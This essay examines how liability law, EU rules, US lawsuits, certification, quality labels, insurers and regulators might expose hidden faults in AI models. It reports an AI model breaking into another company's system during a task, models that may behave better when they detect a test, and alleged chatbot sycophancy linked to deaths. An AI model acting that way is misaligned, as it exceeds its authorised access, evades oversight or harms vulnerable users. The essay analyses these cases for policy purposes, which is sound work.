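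Anthropic could not conceal the incidents before it knew about them, and it published them once it found them. But the threat of losing customers works by influencing decisions, and nobody at Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 should break into another company's system. The company could decide how hard to look for such behaviour. The threat might encourage it to look harder, or discourage it because looking can itself be bad publicity, which is how Merck's executives saw a heart trial.

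The company knew of some of the tendencies behind the incidents, but not what they had led to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and says that earlier system cards had described both. After the incidents, the company raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low".

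### Who gets to look

Outsiders can copy, replay and inspect a model only if they have access to it. The developers let Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' full reasoning and switch off safeguards, neither of which a paying customer can do.

Developers can also withhold models from outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI for testing. AISI later tested it, and the results appear in the October report, but by then the model had been on the market for weeks.

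Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from when they wrote another outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not do so, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

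## Liability, disclosure and outside testing

Anthropic's outside reviewers could see only what the company let them see, and its customers see far less. When buyers cannot judge a product, someone better informed, such as a court, certifier, insurer or regulator, might keep the seller careful. All of them need evidence, and they get it in very different ways.

### Do lawsuits make products safer?

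A liability rule greatly improved the laboratory market for expert services, but real lawsuits are slow and expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argued that for many widely sold products, lawsuits cost more than they are worth.

Polinsky and Shavell count as a benefit of lawsuits only what they add to the pressure a firm already faces. Customers can react strongly to danger. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a US study later attributed this to driver error. Regulators also set safety standards for cars, drugs and aircraft. If customers or regulators have already made a carmaker fit a safety feature, the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing. Many victims also already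 have insurance that covers some of their losses.

For every dollar that victims receive through liability claims, victims and firms together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Firms then raise their prices, which can discourage people from buying useful products. Polinsky and Shavell cite the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Lawsuits raised its price twentyfold and reduced the number of preschool children who got it by more than a million, but its safety did not change.

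But Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers often miss a harm that is small, rare, hard to trace, concealed or many years late. They also think the case for liability is stronger when a firm harms strangers. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, though revenue also depends on the price of oil. Asbestos, Vioxx and Volkswagen's exhaust all involved harms that customers often miss, harms to strangers, or both.

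Their expectation that the market for prescription drugs will work fairly well is harder to defend. It relies on doctors having good information about bad outcomes, but doctors who prescribed Vioxx could not have detected the extra heart attacks among their own patients.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that customers may learn of a danger only after it has done much of its harm. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths before the recall. They added that lawsuits can uncover dangers that customers and regulators then react to, so removing lawsuits might also weaken the pressure from both groups. The histories of asbestos and Vioxx support this, since lawsuits exposed the asbestos makers' letters and Merck's unpublished trials.

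Goldberg and Zipursky also objected that the studies finding no effect on safety had examined only a change from one kind of liability to another. Under the older kind, a victim had to prove that the firm had been careless, broken a promise or lied, while under the newer kind, proving a defect is enough. None of the studies measured how safe products would be if nobody could sue. A 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, based on interviews with executives of large firms, found that product liability influenced designs more than regulation or reputation did, although it often gave firms no clear idea of what to change.

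Polinsky and Shavell (2010) replied in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They also said their critics had ignored the legal costs of product liability and had cited no study in which it reduced accidents. Neither side could cite a direct test, so the dispute is partly about which side should bear the burden of proof.

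On hidden harms, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. AI models are widely sold and journalists watch them closely, which by Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning weakens the case for liability. But journalists mostly find faults that somebody can see, and regulators have much less experience with AI than with cars. The strongest objection to relying on courts is that they may know no more than the market does. Polinsky and Shavell note that if nobody knows how much a precaution would reduce a risk, a judge may not recognise its value either. A Cato Institute article adds that courts may judge new products less reliably than familiar ones, and so discourage products that are safer overall but carry unfamiliar risks.

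### Europe's rules for defective software

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 extends product liability to software, including AI systems. It applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm.

The directive makes this proof easier. A victim with a plausible case can ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results or records of how the model behaved. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Claims about a small rise in a common harm, like the one Vioxx caused, may still fail because the victim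 can't show that the link is likely.

A developer can escape liability if no scientific or technical knowledge anywhere would have allowed someone to find the defect. A developer therefore gains nothing by choosing not to look. The American court in Clarence Borel's case took a similar view of asbestos makers. If the developer keeps control of the product after selling it, for instance by supplying updates, knowledge that emerges during that time counts as well. Countries can restrict or exclude this defence.

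It is unclear how courts will apply this test to a model's dispositions. A judge might have to decide whether a fault counts as discoverable when the best available method finds it only about half the time, as in the AuditBench experiments.

Victims have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and the firm responsible. Their right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Even 25 years would be too short for many people with mesothelioma, but it should be long enough for most harms from an AI model, if anyone can still establish which version was involved.

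The directive's biggest gap for AI advice is purely financial loss. It covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but a tenant who loses her deposit because of a model's bad advice could not claim under it, and neither could a job applicant whom a biased model rejected. The EU had planned a second law to cover a broader range of harms from AI, but withdrew it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) notes that the withdrawal has left parts of the legal position unclear.

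### Lawsuits against chatbot makers in the United States

American claimants have had to bring AI claims under older product-liability law, and their first obstacle is that a chatbot's answers may count as speech instead of a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims over her 14-year-old son's suicide against Character Technologies, which makes chatbots that play characters. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

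Other claims concern sycophancy directly. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI in California. They blamed GPT-4o's design, including its tendency to validate whatever the user felt. OpenAI denied responsibility. In December 2025, the estate of a woman whose son had killed her sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. If so, she was a third party who could not have protected herself by choosing a different chatbot. These are allegations, and it is very hard to prove that a model caused a death.

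A defective-design claim suits a model's disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users, better than a claim about one bad answer does. Under American law, a design is generally defective if a safer one was available at a reasonable cost, and a finding against the design applies to every unit. Claimants could point to a rival's less flattering model as the safer design.

But a court hears such a claim only after somebody has suffered an injury and traced it to the model, so nobody can sue over a disposition that has not yet hurt anyone. These families had a death to investigate, and some had long records of conversations, while people harmed more gradually by flattery have neither.

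### Whether the developer or the professional should pay

Many people will get AI advice indirectly, through a doctor, lawyer or engineer. If the advice is wrong, a court could make either the professional or the developer pay. De Chiara and colleagues built a model to work out which is better.

In their model, a doctor chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one and can ask an AI system for advice. The system is reliable with probability ρ. Otherwise its answer is no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Suppose the risky treatment would harm one patient in five. If the system recommends it, the chance of harm falls to about 7.7% when ρ is 0.5 and about 2.7% when ρ is 0.8. The doctor can reduce the risk further by checking the advice, but this takes effort.

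If the doctor has to pay for any harm, she has good reason to check, but the developer has little reason to spend money on accuracy, because doctors cannot observe that spending and will not pay more for it. The developer invests in accuracy if it has to pay instead, but the doctor then checks less. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the professional should be liable only when checking is critical and she would not do it otherwise. The case for making developers pay gets stronger as models become more accurate.

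Better technology can also make matters worse in this model. A more accurate system gives the doctor less reason to check, and she may stop checking when it is still worthwhile. If doctors become better at catching errors, the developer may put less effort into preventing them.

These results concern errors that a professional can catch by checking. A lawyer can look up a case that the model cites, but she cannot tell from one answer whether the model favours a particular group of clients. If she is liable for faults that checking cannot reveal, she can do little except avoid the model, so the argument for making the developer liable is stronger.

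### Certificates that few buyers understand

A certifier could test models and publish the results, which would let buyers reward good ones before any harm occurred. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, explain why this might fail even if every certificate is accurate. They consider two competing firms that can each sell a reliable or an unreliable model. The reliable one is slower, which every user notices. Only users who understand its certificate notice that it is more reliable. On average, its perceived advantage is

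λ*v* − ℓ,

where λ is the share of users who understand the certificate, *v* is the value of the extra reliability and ℓ is the inconvenience.

Suppose the reliable model saves each user $10 in mistakes but costs them $3 in lost time, a net benefit of $7. If only 20% of users understand the certificate, the perceived advantage is 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so the better model looks $1 worse on average.

Suppose the reliable model also costs the firm $1 more per user to run. The firm gains from offering it only if the perceived advantage is worth more than $1, which requires more than 40% of users to understand the certificate. If only 20% understand it, both firms sell the unreliable model. Users and firms together would be better off if one firm switched, as long as the reliable model was not too expensive to develop. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. A firm can pay to make its certificate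 easier to understand, but this pays off only if enough extra users respond.

Liability can help even if users understand no more than before. If expected damages added $3 per user to the cost of the unreliable model, the reliable one would become $2 cheaper to supply, which outweighs its perceived disadvantage of $1. A firm would then offer it if the development cost were low enough. A legal minimum standard could also force both firms to sell the reliable model. In this example, the gain would be $6 per user before development costs, but the standard would be a poor rule for tasks such as brainstorming, where a fast, cheap model may be good enough.

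Zhang and colleagues assume that the certificate measures what matters, but the official tar figures for light cigarettes did not. They also assume that people ignore a certificate they do not understand. But people may trust a simple label from a body they respect without knowing how it does its tests. That trust would help reliable firms, but it would also make a bad test more harmful.

### How people use quality labels

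In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can use incomplete information about AI quality. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. For each one, they could use their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones. Real models can similarly do well on a benchmark and fail elsewhere. The table shows how much the scores helped.

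| Bad systems among the ten | Bad systems among those with high scores | Extra correct decisions out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 3 of 4 | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

An imperfect score was useful when most systems were good, because it screened out most of the bad ones. It helped much less when nearly all systems were bad, because most of those with high scores were then bad too. AI safety tests have the same problem if many models share a fault that the tests miss.

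The scores changed which systems people chose, but not how often they delegated. Another group had enough information to identify the one good system among ten with certainty, yet delegated only 58% of their decisions. They may have overrated their own judgement or disliked giving up control.

Unlike most users of AI advice, participants in the experiment learned after every decision whether it had been correct. Those without scores still overestimated the number of bad systems when it was low and underestimated it when it was high.

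Restaurant hygiene grades are a well-known example of a label that changed a real market. Diners do not see the kitchen, so in 1998 Los Angeles County began posting inspection grades of A, B or C in restaurant windows. Erlei and colleagues cite research that found such grades improve restaurants' practices and attract customers to cleaner restaurants.

Researchers dispute whether the grades made people healthier. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined that result with better data, and it did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California shortly before the grades began, and illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The grades are therefore good evidence that a simple label can change what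 customers and firms do, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

Hygiene grades also had advantages that an AI label would lack. Diners see the grade when choosing a restaurant, and staff cannot clean a dirty kitchen the instant an inspector arrives, whereas an AI model may detect a test and immediately behave better.

### Activists and insurers

Activists can investigate on behalf of buyers who lack the time or skill. In *Saints and Markets* (2001), Timothy Feddersen and Thomas Gilligan modelled an activist who tells buyers how firms make their products. This information can let a firm profit from better practices that buyers value but cannot observe, even if the activist's goals differ from the buyers' goals. The clean-transport researchers who paid for the road tests of Volkswagen's cars played a similar role, though regulators imposed most of the punishment.

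An activist needs buyers who care and a way to find out the truth. Anyone can question a public chatbot thousands of times and publish any pattern of flattery or bias they find. An outsider has a much harder time showing how an agent would behave in a rare situation, especially without access to its full reasoning.

Insurers have a more direct interest in hidden faults because they may have to pay for them. An insurer could charge less to a developer that allows audits, which would reward safety long before customers noticed it. But insurers can also refuse to cover a risk they cannot measure, as they did with asbestos once claims mounted.

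In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers were seeking permission from regulators to exclude AI risks. One of their worries was that a single faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers can normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

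If an insurance policy excludes harm caused by an AI model, the insured company has to pay for that harm itself, which may make it more careful. But the insurer then loses a reason to inspect the model, and victims lose a source of compensation if the company goes bankrupt. Buyers learn little about a particular model from an exclusion, because an insurer may exclude a safe model if it can't tell whether the model is safe.

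### Evidence that regulators can demand

Courts, certifiers and insurers often depend on what a developer agrees to show them or what a victim already knows. Some regulators can demand evidence before anyone has proved an injury.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can require documents, restrict a model's sale and run its own evaluations, including through technical access that ordinary customers do not have. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

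CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

Subpoenas are good at revealing incidents and what a company knew about them. Internal documents were crucial in the American government's case against the cigarette makers because they showed that the companies had misled the public about what they knew. Subpoenas could similarly reveal a disposition that staff had noticed in tests and the company had described misleadingly to customers, but not one that nobody has noticed.

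Testing the model itself can reveal tendencies that no document records. An evaluator with enough access could replay a decision under different conditions, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5, and find out whether a rare incident reflected a stable tendency. The evaluator would still need skilled staff and tests that the model does not recognise as tests, and a legal right to inspect the model provides neither.

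The EU's AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may be unable to examine a dangerous tendency when it would be easiest to correct. After release, the company may replace the model before the Commission finishes evaluating it, as happened with Mythos 5.
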